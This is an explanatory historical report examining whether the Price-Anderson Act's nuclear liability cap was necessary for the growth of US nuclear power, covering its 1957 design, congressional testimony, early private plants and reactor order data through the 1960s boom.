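# Whether liability caps were necessary for the growth of nuclear power

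## What the 1957 cap did and what "necessary" could mean

The Price-Anderson Act is a United States law of 1957 that settles who pays when a nuclear accident harms people or property outside the plant. Its best-known provision is a liability cap, a legal limit on the total damages payable for one accident, which was $560 million in 1957 and is now about $16.3 billion. Congress adopted the cap after reactor manufacturers and electric utilities said they would not build without protection. Defenders say the American nuclear industry exists because of the cap, while critics call it a subsidy at the expense of people who live downwind. The dispute now also matters for AI, because some proposals would similarly limit what companies owe for harm done by the most capable models.

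After the Second World War the federal government kept a monopoly on reactors and their fuel. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 ended this monopoly and let private companies build and run reactors under licences from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the federal agency in charge of the field. The two most important kinds of company were operators, usually electric utilities, which run the plants and sell the power, and vendors, such as General Electric or Westinghouse, which design and sell the reactors. The law professor Harold Green (1973), in *Nuclear Power*, describes a rush of private interest after 1954 that cooled as soon as firms worked out how distant the profits were. The AEC offered various subsidies, but these did not address the fear of a single enormous claim for damages.

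### An accident without a special law

Without the Price-Anderson Act, people who lost land, health or income in a reactor accident would have to sue under tort law, the general law of compensation for harm, which in the United States is mostly state law. A plaintiff normally has to prove that the defendant was careless. Courts impose strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, for some dangerous activities, but there was no guarantee that every state's courts would treat a reactor that way. *Legislative History of Government Contractor Indemnification Under The Price-Anderson Act* (Brown 2021), a study prepared for a group of nuclear contractors, gives that doubt as one reason why Congress amended the Act in 1966. Since then, after a serious enough accident, the companies must waive defences such as the victim's own negligence, and the victim needs to show only that the accident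 caused the harm.

It is hard to prove that a release caused a particular cancer, because a cancer that appears twenty years later looks like any other. Reitze and Rowe (1987), in *The Price-Anderson Act*, cite the suit against the federal government over its bomb tests in Nevada. The court spent 13 weeks trying 24 representative claims, and only 10 of the 24 plaintiffs recovered anything.

A defendant's insurer pays damages until the policy runs out, and plaintiffs can then go after only the company's own assets. If a company owes more than its assets and insurance together, it is judgment-proof, meaning people can win against it in court and still not collect. According to Green, insurers told Congress that they could offer between $50 million and $65 million for one plant, which was four times the largest liability policy that any single American industrial plant had been able to buy.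 Reitze and Rowe thought that if a utility lost its main asset in an accident and went bankrupt, the victims would have only the private insurance, which by 1987 came to $160 million.

These sums look small beside the damage estimated at the time. In 1957 the AEC's Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that if a reactor at a typical site released all the radioactive material that had built up inside it, the accident could cause up to 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion of property damage, mostly from contaminated land. Green adds that experts regarded the combination of circumstances behind those figures as not credible.

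Even before 1957, a company's liability was limited in effect, because nobody can collect more from a firm than it has, and its shareholders lose at most their shares. But this limit is higher for firms with more assets. A small utility with one plant reaches it quickly, whereas General Electric, with many businesses unrelated to reactors, had far more to lose from selling one that went wrong.

### Four devices in one law

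The U.S. Congress, in *Public Law 85-256* (1957), combined four devices that arguments about "the cap" often run together.

The Act required any plant able to produce 100,000 kilowatts of electricity or more to carry as much liability cover as private insurers would sell, then $60 million. This helped victims by ensuring that at least that much money would be available. It also suited the insurers, who, according to Green, did not want a government scheme to exclude them from a promising line of business.

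The government added an indemnity on top of the private insurance, promising to pay damages that a company owed beyond its cover. The AEC would pay up to $500 million per accident. It charged operators $30 a year for every thousand kilowatts of a reactor's heat output, so a plant of 600,000 thermal kilowatts would pay $18,000 a year. The indemnity protected both companies and victims, and taxpayers carried the risk.

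The 1957 act protected suppliers by defining the "person indemnified" as the licensee "and any other person who may be liable". The same insurance and federal money therefore covered the reactor vendor, the maker of a faulty valve and, as Reitze and Rowe observe, even an airline whose negligence caused a plane to crash into the reactor. Lawyers use the term "channeling" for rules that protect suppliers by placing all accident liability, or its whole cost, on the plant operator. The American version channels the cost rather than the liability. A victim may still sue the vendor, but the payment comes from the cover that the operator had to arrange.

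Finally, the cap itself limited the combined liability of everyone involved in one accident to $500 million plus the required insurance, or $560 million in total. Legal costs came out of the same sum. If claims seemed likely to exceed the limit, the AEC or any of the companies could ask a federal court to halt payments, divide the money and set some aside for illnesses that had not yet appeared. This would have been much like a bankruptcy, except that the companies would have stayed solvent.

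The Act's coverage excluded workers' compensation claims and damage to property on the site, including the reactor, so an operator could still lose a very expensive plant.

Invented figures make it easier to see who gains from what. Suppose an accident does $2 billion of damage, the utility has $300 million that plaintiffs could reach, and the vendor has $1 billion.

| | No Act, only the utility liable | No Act, utility and vendor liable | The 1957 Act |
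|---|---|---|---|
| Insurers pay | $60m | $60m | $60m |
| Utility pays | $300m | $300m | $0 |
| Vendor pays | $0 | $1,000m | $0 |
| Taxpayers pay | $0 | $0 | $500m |
| Victims never recover | $1,640m | $640m | $1,440m |

Victims do better under the Act than they would if they could collect only from the utility, but much worse than if they could also collect from a rich vendor. Most disputes about whether Price-Anderson protected the public or the industry depend on which comparison a writer makes.

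If the law had kept the insurance and the indemnity but not the cap, victims could have sought compensation from the companies once the $560 million ran out. In the example, they would get another $300 million from the utility, or $1.3 billion from the utility and vendor together. The cap alone therefore transfers that amount from victims to the companies' shareholders and creditors. It transfers nothing in an accident that costs less than $560 million.

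### The Act today

The structure has survived, but in 1975 Congress began to replace the federal indemnity with retrospective premiums, which every reactor operator must pay, up to a set amount, after an accident at any one reactor. The Congressional Research Service's briefing *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes the current layers. Each plant site carries $500 million of private insurance. Above that, operators owe up to $158.0 million for each of the 95 covered reactors, or about $15.0 billion in total. A 5 percent surcharge can raise the payment to $165.9 million per reactor and the whole fund, including the private insurance, to about $16.3 billion, which is also the cap on liability.

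The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026) counts 94 licensed reactors in the United States. The pool includes one more unit, at San Onofre in California, which no longer runs, according to the *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC took over the AEC's licensing work in the 1970s. It puts the average insurance premium for a site with one reactor at about $1.1 million in 2025.

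The second layer is money that operators have promised to pay, and it would come in slowly. No operator has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in a year, so the full $158.0 million per reactor would take more than six years to collect. Private insurance coverage has not kept up with inflation. Consumer prices have risen roughly elevenfold since 1957, so today's $500 million is worth less than the original $60 million was.

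In 2024 Congress extended the government's authority to cover new reactors to December 31, 2065, a date now in *Title 42* of the U.S. Code. Reactors that already have cover keep it for as long as they operate, so the expiry date matters only to plants not yet licensed. Reactors below 100 megawatts are still under something close to the 1957 scheme, with a liability limit of $560 million and federal money above the required insurance.

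If damages exceed the cap, the statute commits Congress to review the accident and take whatever action it finds necessary to compensate the public. The statute doesn't specify a source for the money, but it lets Congress charge the operators. The Congressional Research Service compares the cap with the damages from Fukushima, where three reactors released radiation in 2011 and public damages have passed $90 billion. Liability for a similar American accident would be limited to $47.8 billion, because the cap would apply to each reactor separately.

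No American nuclear accident has come close to reaching the cap. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 cost the insurance pools about $71 million, including legal costs, when $140 million of private insurance was in force. The cap has therefore never reduced a victim's compensation. Any effect it had on the industry came from changing what companies expected, which is much harder to document than payments.

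### Necessary for what?

"The cap was necessary" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them may be no evidence at all for another.

"Necessary" can mean that the country would have had no nuclear power at all without the cap. This is the least plausible version, because the government could have built plants itself. In 1956 Democrats in Congress backed the Gore-Holifield bill, which would have directed the AEC to build and own several commercial-size plants. The Senate passed it and the House voted it down. Government plants would still have needed private contractors, and contractors wanted indemnity too. But Brown traces contractor indemnity back to the wartime bomb project, where the government wrote it into the contracts. A government that builds reactors at public expense can promise to pay any damages its contractors owe without limiting what victims may claim.

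Most people who call the Act necessary are making a narrower claim, that privately owned nuclear power needed the cap. Green writes of a roadblock to private development. Reitze and Rowe, who thought the compensation far too low, still expected no new private construction if the Act lapsed. The Congressional Research Service called the liability limits "crucial in establishing the commercial nuclear power industry". When opponents of two planned plants challenged the Act, its defenders argued before the Supreme Court that the government would have built reactors itself if private firms had stayed away. Chief Justice Warren Burger replied in 1978 that, right or wrong, this did not change the fact that private companies were operating the plants. That is a reasonable answer to the question of who may sue, but it leaves open whether private ownership justified the cap.

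The claim can also be about speed and scale. Perhaps utilities would have built reactors without the cap, but later, or fewer of them, or smaller ones farther from cities. This reading best fits the Act's stated purpose, to "encourage the development of the atomic energy industry". It is also the hardest to refute, since it comes in degrees and nobody can count the reactors in a United States that never passed the law. The claim also depends on the period it covers. Congress offered the original indemnity only for licences issued before August 1, 1967, because it believed that a record of safe operation would bring private insurers in. Saying that a young industry needed a cap for ten years is different from saying that it will still need one in 2065.

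For each version, one must also specify which of the four devices was necessary. If companies mainly wanted somebody to pay the first half billion dollars, the indemnity was enough without the cap. If they feared an accident costing several billion, only the cap would have protected them. Green reads the hearings as showing that industry witnesses foresaw possible claims well above $500 million, which suggests the cap was the necessary device, at least judging by what they said.

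### Losses that went somewhere

The rival account is that the cap mainly moved the cost of accidents onto victims and taxpayers. Reitze and Rowe argue that people who live near a plant subsidise electricity users who may live far away. A federal district court in North Carolina took a similar view in a suit over two Duke Power Company plants. According to the summary in the Environmental Law Reporter's *Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc. v. United States Atomic Energy Commission* (1977), the judge found that the Act irrationally placed the cost of nuclear accidents on only a few citizens. The Supreme Court reversed him the next year.

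The cap could have been necessary and also have shifted risk to the public, though people usually offer the second claim as a rebuttal of the first. Limiting who owes for a large accident does not reduce the loss, so a cap can reassure a company only by leaving some of the loss with somebody else. If the cap was necessary, it was necessary because it moved risk. General Electric might have walked away without the Act, and the neighbours of every reactor since might still have carried part of its risk without compensation. The cap shifted risk without being necessary only if the companies would have built reactors regardless, in which case the public bore this risk for something it was going to get anyway.

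Three kinds of evidence could help to tell these cases apart, though each has a catch.

Companies that ordered reactors before September 1957 committed money without a cap, but their orders don't settle whether they would have built without one. The Act covered licences going back to August 30, 1954. A utility that ordered a reactor in 1955 may have counted on Congress to act before anyone loaded fuel, and could have stopped work if Congress had not. Later lapses in the law are very little help either, because existing plants kept their cover throughout and no utility was ordering reactors at the time. Brown records that the authority to cover new power plants lapsed between August 2002 and February 2003 and again from the end of 2003 to August 2005.

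Countries without a liability cap offer a better comparison. Brown lists Finland, Germany, Japan and Switzerland as having unlimited nuclear liability, and all four built reactors. A country can leave the operator's liability uncapped and still shield the vendor completely or back the operator with public money. If reactors were built under such rules, the cap was unnecessary there, but the indemnity or the channeling of liability to the operator may have been necessary.

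The last kind of evidence compares the cap's value to an operator with the cost of a plant. Economists estimate that value as an implicit subsidy, the amount an operator saves by not having to insure or pay for damages above the limit. If the subsidy is a tiny share of a reactor's cost, it probably did not decide whether utilities built. But an average hides what executives said they feared. A one-in-a-million chance each year of losing $1 billion has an expected cost of only $1,000 a year, yet a board may still refuse to risk the company's survival.

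## The United States, 1956 to 1957

Francis McCune, who ran General Electric's atomic products division, raised the liability question in Congress in 1954, during hearings on the bill that would end the government's monopoly and let private companies own reactors. Mazuzan and Walker (1985), in *Controlling the Atom*, report that he expected firms to buy whatever insurance they could find and wanted the government to provide for losses above that. He told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which controlled nuclear legislation in both houses, that a major accident could cost more than the assets of any contractor or insurer.

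Congress did not resolve the question of liability in 1954. The committee had no data, it did not want to hold up the bill, and nobody expected a private reactor to start running for years. The Atomic Energy Act of that year put private owners at a disadvantage. They had to lease their fuel from the AEC, and to get a licence they had to free the government of responsibility for any damage the fuel caused. The AEC could still indemnify the contractors who ran its own plants, but not companies that owned their reactors.

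### What insurers offered and who thought it was enough

By March 1955 the AEC had given ten insurance executives security clearances to study its records and visit its plants. They reported in June that the chance of a reactor accident was remote, but that one could be worse than anything industry had known. They were mainly concerned about claims from people and businesses outside the plant. Damage to the reactor worried them less, since insurers already covered boilers and machinery. They took no position on whether the government should carry part of the risk.

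No single insurer could cover a reactor, so insurers had formed three pools by May 1956. Two pools of stock companies, which belong to shareholders, together expected to offer about $50 million per plant. A pool of mutual companies, which belong to their policyholders, hoped to add $11 million to $15 million. The Act's $60 million figure came from these estimates. The liability pool sold its first policy in March 1957.

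The offer reflected how much money insurers could assemble for one accident when they had no past claims to base a price on. Chet Holifield, a California Democrat on the Joint Committee, instead took it as the insurers' judgment of reactor safety. He argued that if hardheaded insurance companies would not fully cover a reactor, Congress should not let anyone build one near a city.

Companies that planned to build reactors disagreed about how urgent the problem was. When the AEC asked for their views in 1955, General Electric, a public utility in Nebraska and Commonwealth Edison of Chicago wanted legislation soon. Westinghouse, Detroit Edison, Yankee Atomic and Consolidated Edison of New York were unsure and willing to wait for the insurers to finish their work. Consolidated Edison's president, Hudson Searing, told the Joint Committee that year that his company was large enough to take substantial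 risks and would build a reactor without federal money. He thought insurers had three or four years to find an answer before the plant could hurt anyone. Still, he asked for government insurance for the sake of smaller companies.

A panel led by the newspaper publisher Robert McKinney, which the Joint Committee had asked to study the prospects of atomic energy, was even less worried. In January 1956 it told the committee that a lack of insurance would not delay any substantial private activity for at least two or three years. It called a federal insurance programme a threat to private enterprise and thought it should be a last resort.

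### Who wanted the ceiling

Two members of the Joint Committee introduced bills in the first week of March 1956. Melvin Price's bill would have let the AEC indemnify owners, designers and manufacturers against claims from the public that private insurance didn't cover. Sterling Cole's would have limited everyone's combined liability to twice the plant's original cost. Some lawyers doubted that Cole's bill was constitutional.

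Later that month the committee brought the industry, the insurers and the AEC together for a closed two-day seminar. The utilities and vendors said that nobody could calculate the largest possible loss, so they needed complete indemnification, meaning that the government would pay every claim above the private insurance, however large. Searing had changed his mind by then. He said Consolidated Edison would still build its reactor but would not put fuel in it until somebody solved the insurance problem. Other utilities said they would not even start construction.

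The AEC's staff wrote a bill that gave the companies what they had asked for. It set no limit on the indemnity or on what victims could claim. The staff thought that any figure would be arbitrary, that a limit on claims invited a constitutional challenge, and that the public should get full compensation. According to the minutes of an AEC meeting on the draft, Commissioner Thomas Murray's main concern was whether it removed every obstacle of this kind to private construction, and he supported it if it did. The agency most eager to see private reactors built was therefore ready to go to Congress without a liability cap.

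The ceiling in the final Act came from Senator Clinton Anderson of New Mexico, the committee's chairman, who had once owned an insurance agency, and James Ramey, its staff director. In Mazuzan and Walker's account, Ramey had no hard evidence for a realistic figure and suggested $500 million as the midpoint between zero and a billion dollars. In *Nuclear Power and the Price-Anderson Act* (1990), Johnson, who interviewed Ramey in 1983, reports that he described a "cut it down the middle" compromise between an industry that wanted unlimited indemnity and members of Congress who wanted none. On either account, nobody derived the figure from an estimate of damage or a study of what it would take to get companies to build.

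Anderson wanted a limit for budgetary reasons. He doubted that Congress would pass "a blank check" for every reactor accident, and he warned that if the industry disliked $500 million, it might get nothing. Welch (1986), a campaigner against the Act, adds in *Limiting Liability* that Anderson did not want to frighten the country or Congress with a larger sum.

With the indemnity capped at $500 million, any company with assets would again have been exposed to claims above $560 million, which the industry had said it could not accept. So Anderson's proposal also limited the companies' liability, and therefore what victims could claim, to the insurance plus the indemnity. As under the AEC's bill, a utility or vendor would pay nothing beyond its insurance. But losses above $560 million would now fall on victims instead of taxpayers, and victims would have to hope for help from a later Congress.

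Either a liability cap or an unlimited government indemnity could have freed companies from the largest claims. The industry asked for unlimited indemnity and the AEC proposed it, but the proposal failed because Congress preferred a fixed commitment. The cap was necessary only in the sense that Congress was unwilling to pay for unlimited indemnity.

The unlimited promise would probably also have cost the government little. Every official witness thought a catastrophe extremely unlikely, and Anderson himself said that if the hazard was so small, the government could take it on without endangering its credit.

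### The figure survives the evidence

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's public hearings, *Governmental Indemnity* (1956), took place on six days in May and June. Harold Price, who ran the AEC's licensing work, testified that there was no sound basis for $500 million or any other particular figure. Commissioner Willard Libby then unintentionally undercut him by estimating that a complete release from a 100,000-kilowatt reactor would do between $50 million and $200 million of property damage. Anderson asked whether there was any point in talking about a billion dollars, or even half a billion. Libby answered only that conditions might be worse than he had assumed.

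His figures were for kilowatts of heat, and a power plant produces roughly four kilowatts of heat for each kilowatt of electricity. In June the AEC sent the committee new estimates. For a plant producing 200,000 kilowatts of electricity, the planned size of Commonwealth Edison's Dresden station in Illinois, a complete release could cause between $180 million and $900 million in property damage. The upper estimate was well above the proposed cap, even without counting deaths or injuries. The committee kept its cap, and the AEC did not fight for its own bill. Commissioner Harold Vance told the committee that passing a bill that session mattered more than which bill passed.

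The Brookhaven study, published in March 1957, estimated $7 billion of property damage in its worst case, more than twelve times the cap. It set no upper limit on possible damage, which supported the AEC's original case for unlimited indemnity, but the committee kept the indemnity limit at $500 million.

*Price-Anderson Act under Attack* (Earley, 1978) quotes the Senate committee report, which justified the limit on liability as a use of Congress's power over bankruptcy, since hardly any firm could survive claims of $500 million beyond its insurance. This argument has some merit, because a utility without enough assets cannot pay, whatever the law says it owes. But the Act limited the combined liability of everyone involved, so victims who had exhausted the utility's assets could not then collect from the vendor. And if bankruptcy would already have stopped most claims, the cap was worth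 less to the companies than their testimony implied, though it did benefit shareholders by letting their company survive an accident.

### What the witnesses asked for

Judge McMillan reprinted the main passages of testimony from 1956 and 1957 in his 1977 decision against the Act in the Duke Power case. He took them as proof that the Act's "limitation on liability, or its equivalent" had been a precondition for nuclear plants. The words "or its equivalent" are important because none of the five witnesses he quoted asked for a limit on liability.

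Elmer Lindseth, president of the Cleveland Electric Illuminating Company, speaking as a member of the utilities' committee on atomic power, predicted a formidable roadblock unless companies could get adequate insurance or indemnity. R. T. Schacht, who managed the Nebraska utility, said that getting adequate insurance at a reasonable cost could be a major obstacle to building reactors "by anyone other than the Federal Government". Charles Weaver, a vice president of Westinghouse, wanted legislation to solve the liability problem. He said Westinghouse could not go ahead with its testing reactor at Waltz Mill, Pennsylvania, if the necessary "financial protection" was not reasonably available.

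McCune made the bluntest statement. He told the committee in March 1957 that if Congress did not pass "appropriate legislation", he would have to recommend stopping work on Dresden soon after the session ended. He also thought that General Electric should not take on any comparable project. When a congressman asked whether the company would leave the field altogether, McCune replied that without protection there would be no market, so nobody would stay in the field.

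Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, made a milder claim than the vendors, who talked about stopping. He said that nothing else the committee might do would accelerate nuclear power as much. Vance, another government witness, had similarly said in 1956 that the reactor programme would be delayed if no bill passed.

Later accounts have made the demand more specific than it was. Welch writes that General Electric threatened to withdraw unless Congress passed "a limitation on liability", but McCune's words in the ruling are "appropriate legislation". Earley concludes from the same testimony that the industry could not have survived without some type of insurance programme. Earley's conclusion fits the wording better, but it gives little support to the claim that the cap itself was needed.

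By March 1957 the bill before the committee included the ceiling, and nearly all the witnesses endorsed the bill. McCune surely considered it appropriate. The industry gladly accepted the ceiling, but it had asked for complete protection before the ceiling was added, and the AEC's version would have protected it just as well. Component suppliers and others later demanded a ceiling specifically, when Congress was considering renewal in 1975.

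### Plants begun before the Act

*How the Price-Anderson Act Failed the Nuclear Industry* (1990), a law journal article, makes the strong form of the claim, describing private industry as reluctant at first and as taking part only after the Act limited its liability. But several private projects were well under way before the Act passed in September 1957. They are a significant exception, since the same article counts only six reactors ordered in the whole decade.

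| Plant | Owner | Progress before the Act | Protection against claims from the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shippingport, Pennsylvania | The federal government owned the reactor | Nearly finished; started up in December 1957 | The AEC could indemnify the company running it |
| Dresden, Illinois | Commonwealth Edison | Construction permit in 1956; work under way | No federal indemnity; General Electric could stop work |
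| Indian Point, New York | Consolidated Edison | Construction permit in 1956 | No federal indemnity; owner would not load fuel without a solution |
| Fermi, Michigan | Power Reactor Development Company, a group led by Detroit Edison's president | Construction permit in 1956 | No federal indemnity |
| Yankee Rowe, Massachusetts | Yankee Atomic, a company formed by New England utilities | At an earlier stage than the others | No federal indemnity |

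Shippingport provides little evidence of whether private companies were willing to take the risk, because the government carried it. Duquesne Light, the Pittsburgh utility, ran the plant, but the AEC owned the reactor and Westinghouse had designed it under government contract.

The private plants are better evidence. Dresden and Indian Point were large for their time, with planned outputs of 200,000 and 265,000 kilowatts. Indian Point was 24 miles from New York City, and Consolidated Edison committed to the project in 1955, before either liability bill existed. Fermi was more daring. It was a fast breeder reactor, which makes more fuel than it uses, and it was cooled by liquid sodium, which can burn or explode on contact with air or water. The site was about 30 miles from both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's safety advisers doubted that existing knowledge justified the project, but the company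 building it pressed for its permit anyway.

Good evidence from Dresden supports the defender's reply that these companies expected a law. McCune told Congress that all of General Electric's civilian nuclear contracts allowed the company to stop work if it could not get liability protection. Searing took a cruder version of the same position in 1956. Walker Cisler, Detroit Edison's president and the head of the Fermi project, testified that year, while his company's application was before the AEC, that adequate insurance against a catastrophe was an absolute necessity.

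The expectation of a liability law does not fully explain why companies went ahead with reactors. When Searing announced his reactor in 1955, he was counting on private insurers, and Congress had not yet promised anything. The Price-Anderson bill died without a vote in July 1956, and Dresden was still under construction eight months later. But General Electric could reasonably have treated the failure as a delay, since Republican leaders had promised to bring the bill back in the next Congress.

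The early projects refute the claim that private companies would not commit themselves to nuclear power until the cap was law. They don't show that any company would have run a reactor without protection, because no private company had yet run a power reactor. The companies had risked their own money on construction, but they would not face the risk that the Act addressed, a ruinous claim from the public, for years.

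### Whether the threats were credible

If General Electric had carried out its threat, it would have given up its place in a market that it expected to grow and left a large customer with a half-built power station. But going ahead without protection could have cost it far more. A vendor is paid for a reactor once but might face claims for as long as the plant runs, and General Electric would have been risking all its other businesses for a few early sales. A cautious board could well have refused to take that risk.

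The clauses in General Electric's contracts are better evidence than the testimony, because the company had to get its customers to accept them, and a customer gives something up when it agrees that its supplier may withdraw. But the clauses show only that General Electric wanted the right to withdraw, and nobody knows whether it would have used that right.

Westinghouse's threat was narrower because Weaver was talking about a test reactor. By stopping it, Westinghouse would have lost a research facility, not a customer's power plant. The company could also fall back on government work, where the AEC could indemnify its contractors.

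However, the witnesses had strong reasons to exaggerate. The Act would cost vendors nothing and operators very little, so a company that meant to build anyway gained by saying that it would not. If Congress passed the bill, nobody could prove that the company would have built without it. The AEC was not impartial either, because its job was to promote the industry as well as to regulate it.

Given its timing, the companies' change of position could have been either sincere or strategic. In 1955 Westinghouse and Consolidated Edison were willing to wait. By the spring of 1956 Searing would not load fuel without a solution, and later Weaver would not go ahead with his test reactor. Searing changed his position within weeks of the first bills, once help from Congress looked likely, which may suggest strategy. But he had also been relying on the insurers, and it was becoming clear that they would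 stop at around $60 million.

The threats would have mattered less if the government had been ready to build reactors itself, as the Gore-Holifield bill would have required. Holifield wanted these reactors on isolated government sites, where an accident would harm fewer people. Democrats on the Joint Committee treated this bill and the indemnity bill as parts of one programme. On July 24, 1956 the House sent Gore-Holifield back to committee by 203 votes to 191, with Democrats from coal states joining the Republicans. The Democratic leadership then declined to bring up the indemnity bill, which the Republicans wanted. The indemnity bill passed the next year, after Anderson had added public hearings on reactor licences. The House approved it by voice vote with barely a quorum present. Holifield was the only member of the Joint Committee to dissent.

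Government construction would have suited the vendors, because they could have sold reactors to the AEC with an indemnity. Their refusal to build for private owners is more believable as a result, since it did not mean leaving the reactor business. Nor would a refusal necessarily have ended American nuclear power. The private utilities had more to fear, because reactors they declined to build might have become publicly owned. The main obstacle to government construction was Eisenhower, who told Republican leaders the day after the House vote that he would have vetoed the bill. A veto might have been harder if General Electric had already stopped work at Dresden.

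## US reactor orders under the cap

The Price-Anderson Act, which took effect in September 1957, removed the reason companies had given for holding back, but they did not rush to build. Utilities and government agencies ordered ten reactors from 1957 to 1959, one in 1960 and none in 1961, according to the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*.

Orders did not rise sharply until the mid-1960s, with 7 in 1965, 20 in 1966 and 29 in 1967. They fell to 9 in 1969, then climbed to a peak of 42 in 1973. Utilities ordered 28 more in 1974 but only 13 in the next four years, the last two in 1978. The table groups the orders by the dates of the law.

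| Years | Authority to cover new plants | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1953–1956 | None yet | 5 | 0 |
| 1957–1965 | Original Act, for licences issued before August 1967 | 24 | 0 |
| 1966–1975 | First extension, to August 1977 | 221 | 29 |
| 1976–1988 | 1975 renewal, to August 1987 | 9 | 91 |
| 1989–2003 | 1988 renewal, to August 2002, then a short extension to the end of 2003 | 0 | 4 |

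Congress renewed the authority again in 2005, to the end of 2025, and in 2024, to the end of 2065.

The cap was in force during both the boom and the collapse in reactor orders, and it stayed at $560 million until 1982. A constant cap can't explain why orders rose and then fell, so it was not enough to make the industry grow. It could still have been necessary for that growth. The order data can't settle this, because they include no years in which utilities badly wanted reactors and the law offered them no protection.

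### Turnkey contracts and other causes of the boom

Montgomery and Quirk (1978), in *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power*, explain why orders had stopped by 1961. The light-water reactor, which uses ordinary water as its coolant, was the most promising design, but small reactors could not compete with coal. Larger ones were expected to cost less per kilowatt, but utilities would not risk the money and the AEC showed no interest in subsidising them. In 1962 the Joint Committee set aside $20 million to help pay for commercial-size plants, and two orders followed, for Connecticut Yankee and San Onofre in California. Even after the subsidy, these plants cost their owners around $180 per kilowatt, compared with $110 to $160 for a coal plant.

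General Electric changed this in December 1963 by agreeing to build the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for a fixed price of $66 million, with no AEC subsidy. This was a "turnkey" contract, under which the vendor designs the plant, builds it, gets it licensed and hands it to the utility ready to run. At that price, the utility projected that Oyster Creek would be cheaper than a coal plant. According to *Containing the Atom* (Walker 1992), the official history of nuclear regulation in these years, General Electric expected to lose money on the deal but hoped that it would open the market. Westinghouse matched the offer. By the middle of 1966, when General Electric stopped selling on these terms, the industry had signed 13 turnkey contracts.

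Montgomery and Quirk estimate that the two vendors lost about $1.1 billion on these plants, though they call their plant-by-plant figures educated guesses at best. That is nearly twice the liability cap, and the companies had told Congress they could not risk a catastrophic claim. The losses show how much they wanted this market, which makes it a little harder to believe that they would have stayed out without the cap. However, they had not planned to lose so much. Most of the overruns came from higher labour and licensing costs after 1966, when the contracts were already signed. A company can also survive a billion dollars of losses spread over a dozen plants and several years more easily than one claim of the same size.

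Federal support also helped. Westinghouse had developed its reactor for the Navy's submarines, and General Electric's drew heavily on work at a government laboratory. The AEC built and owned the plants that enriched uranium, and did most of the research on radioactive waste. A 1964 law let companies own their fuel, which lowered the expected cost of running a reactor.

Utilities also had good reasons to want large new power stations. Electricity use had been growing by about 7 percent a year, doubling every decade. Companies were linking their networks, so a utility could build a very large plant and sell the surplus to its neighbours. Coal plants were drawing complaints about dirty air. Montgomery and Quirk add that regulators let utilities earn a return on the capital they invested, so an expensive plant with cheap fuel raised their permitted profits. In 1966 the Tennessee Valley Authority,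 a federal power company in coal country, ordered two reactors of 1,065 megawatts each, and many in the industry took this as proof that nuclear power had become competitive.

Vendors estimated the cost of large plants by extrapolating from small ones, since no operating reactor was much larger than 200 megawatts. Utilities expected reactors ordered in 1966 to cost about $125 per kilowatt, but the completed ones cost about $240. For those ordered in 1968, the estimate was $155 and the actual cost was about $460. Many orders in the boom years were therefore based on estimates that were too low, and accurate forecasts would probably have reduced the number of orders whatever the liability law.

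### Why the industry wanted ten more years

Walker thinks that without the government's indemnity programme the industry would have grown "much more slowly, if at all". He means the whole scheme rather than the cap, and the companies described their needs in similar terms when the Act came up for renewal.

The ten-year limit on cover for new plants began to matter in 1963. That year Jersey Central, a utility about to order the Oyster Creek reactor, asked whether the Act would cover a plant that had a construction permit by August 1967 but would not be finished until 1968. It told the AEC that reactor vendors apparently all agreed that government indemnity was "indispensable" to any owner. The AEC's lawyers and the Joint Committee thought the permit was enough. Congress confirmed this in 1964, despite opposition from the coal industry, which wanted the government to stop subsidising its competitor.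 By then Jersey Central had already ordered the reactor.

During the hearing on this amendment, Chet Holifield asked the AEC, almost in passing, to update the 1957 Brookhaven accident study. For the update, the scientists assumed a reactor producing 1,000 megawatts of electricity, at least five times as large as the one in the original study. In their worst case, the core melted, the safety systems failed and the containment building had a large hole in it. Such an accident could contaminate at least 10,000 square kilometres and do $17 billion of damage, about thirty times the cap.

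The AEC also hired a consulting firm, the Planning Research Corporation, to estimate how likely such an accident was. The firm had data from about 1,500 reactor-years without a catastrophe, and concluded with 95 percent confidence that the chance of one was at most one in 500 per reactor-year. At that rate, 1,500 reactor-years would produce three catastrophes on average, and the chance of seeing none would be about 5 percent. The firm believed that the true figure was much lower, but there was not yet enough operating experience to prove it. An insurer trying to price the risk would have had the same problem.

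These results put the AEC in an awkward position. If it assumed that the safety systems would work, it would estimate little damage outside the plant and the Act would be hard to justify. If it assumed that they would fail, it would give opponents of nuclear power frightening numbers. It chose not to publish the study. In June 1965 it sent the Joint Committee a two-page letter saying that major accidents were even less likely than before but could be worse, so the need for the Act was greater. Commissioner John Palfrey had warned his colleagues that, because the AEC was considering reactors near cities, it would be telling the public that the risk was small enough for city residents to bear but "not small enough for the reactor manufacturers or operators to assume".

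At the hearings that month, utilities and vendors all described the Act as essential. Insurers' growing confidence was supposed to make it unnecessary, but they raised their offer by only $14 million, to $74 million per plant. Holifield had wanted $100 million. The insurers replied that their reserves were too small, and promised to try to reach that figure within ten years. Private cover had grown by less than a quarter since 1957, while the plants on order were several times larger, so by the industry's own reasoning the case for protection was stronger in 1965 than when the Act passed.

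Brice O'Brien, a lawyer for the National Coal Association, proposed making companies liable for any damage above the government's $500 million indemnity. This would have kept the indemnity but removed the cap, testing whether companies needed it. Congress did not adopt the proposal. In Walker's account, the AEC answered that victims could always appeal to Congress and that the limit was constitutional, but neither point bears on whether companies would have stopped building without the cap.

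Congress extended the Act for ten years in 1965, and the boom began the next year. This timing could support the case for the Act. Utilities that applied for construction permits in 1966 waited about 12 months on average, so those that applied after the summer would probably have missed the old deadline of August 1967. Without the extension, nearly all the reactors ordered in 1967 and many of those ordered in 1966 would have had no cover, and utilities might have ordered far fewer. But Congress had never given utilities much reason to expect that the Act would lapse, and the other causes of the boom all arrived in the same few years.

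### Why orders stopped

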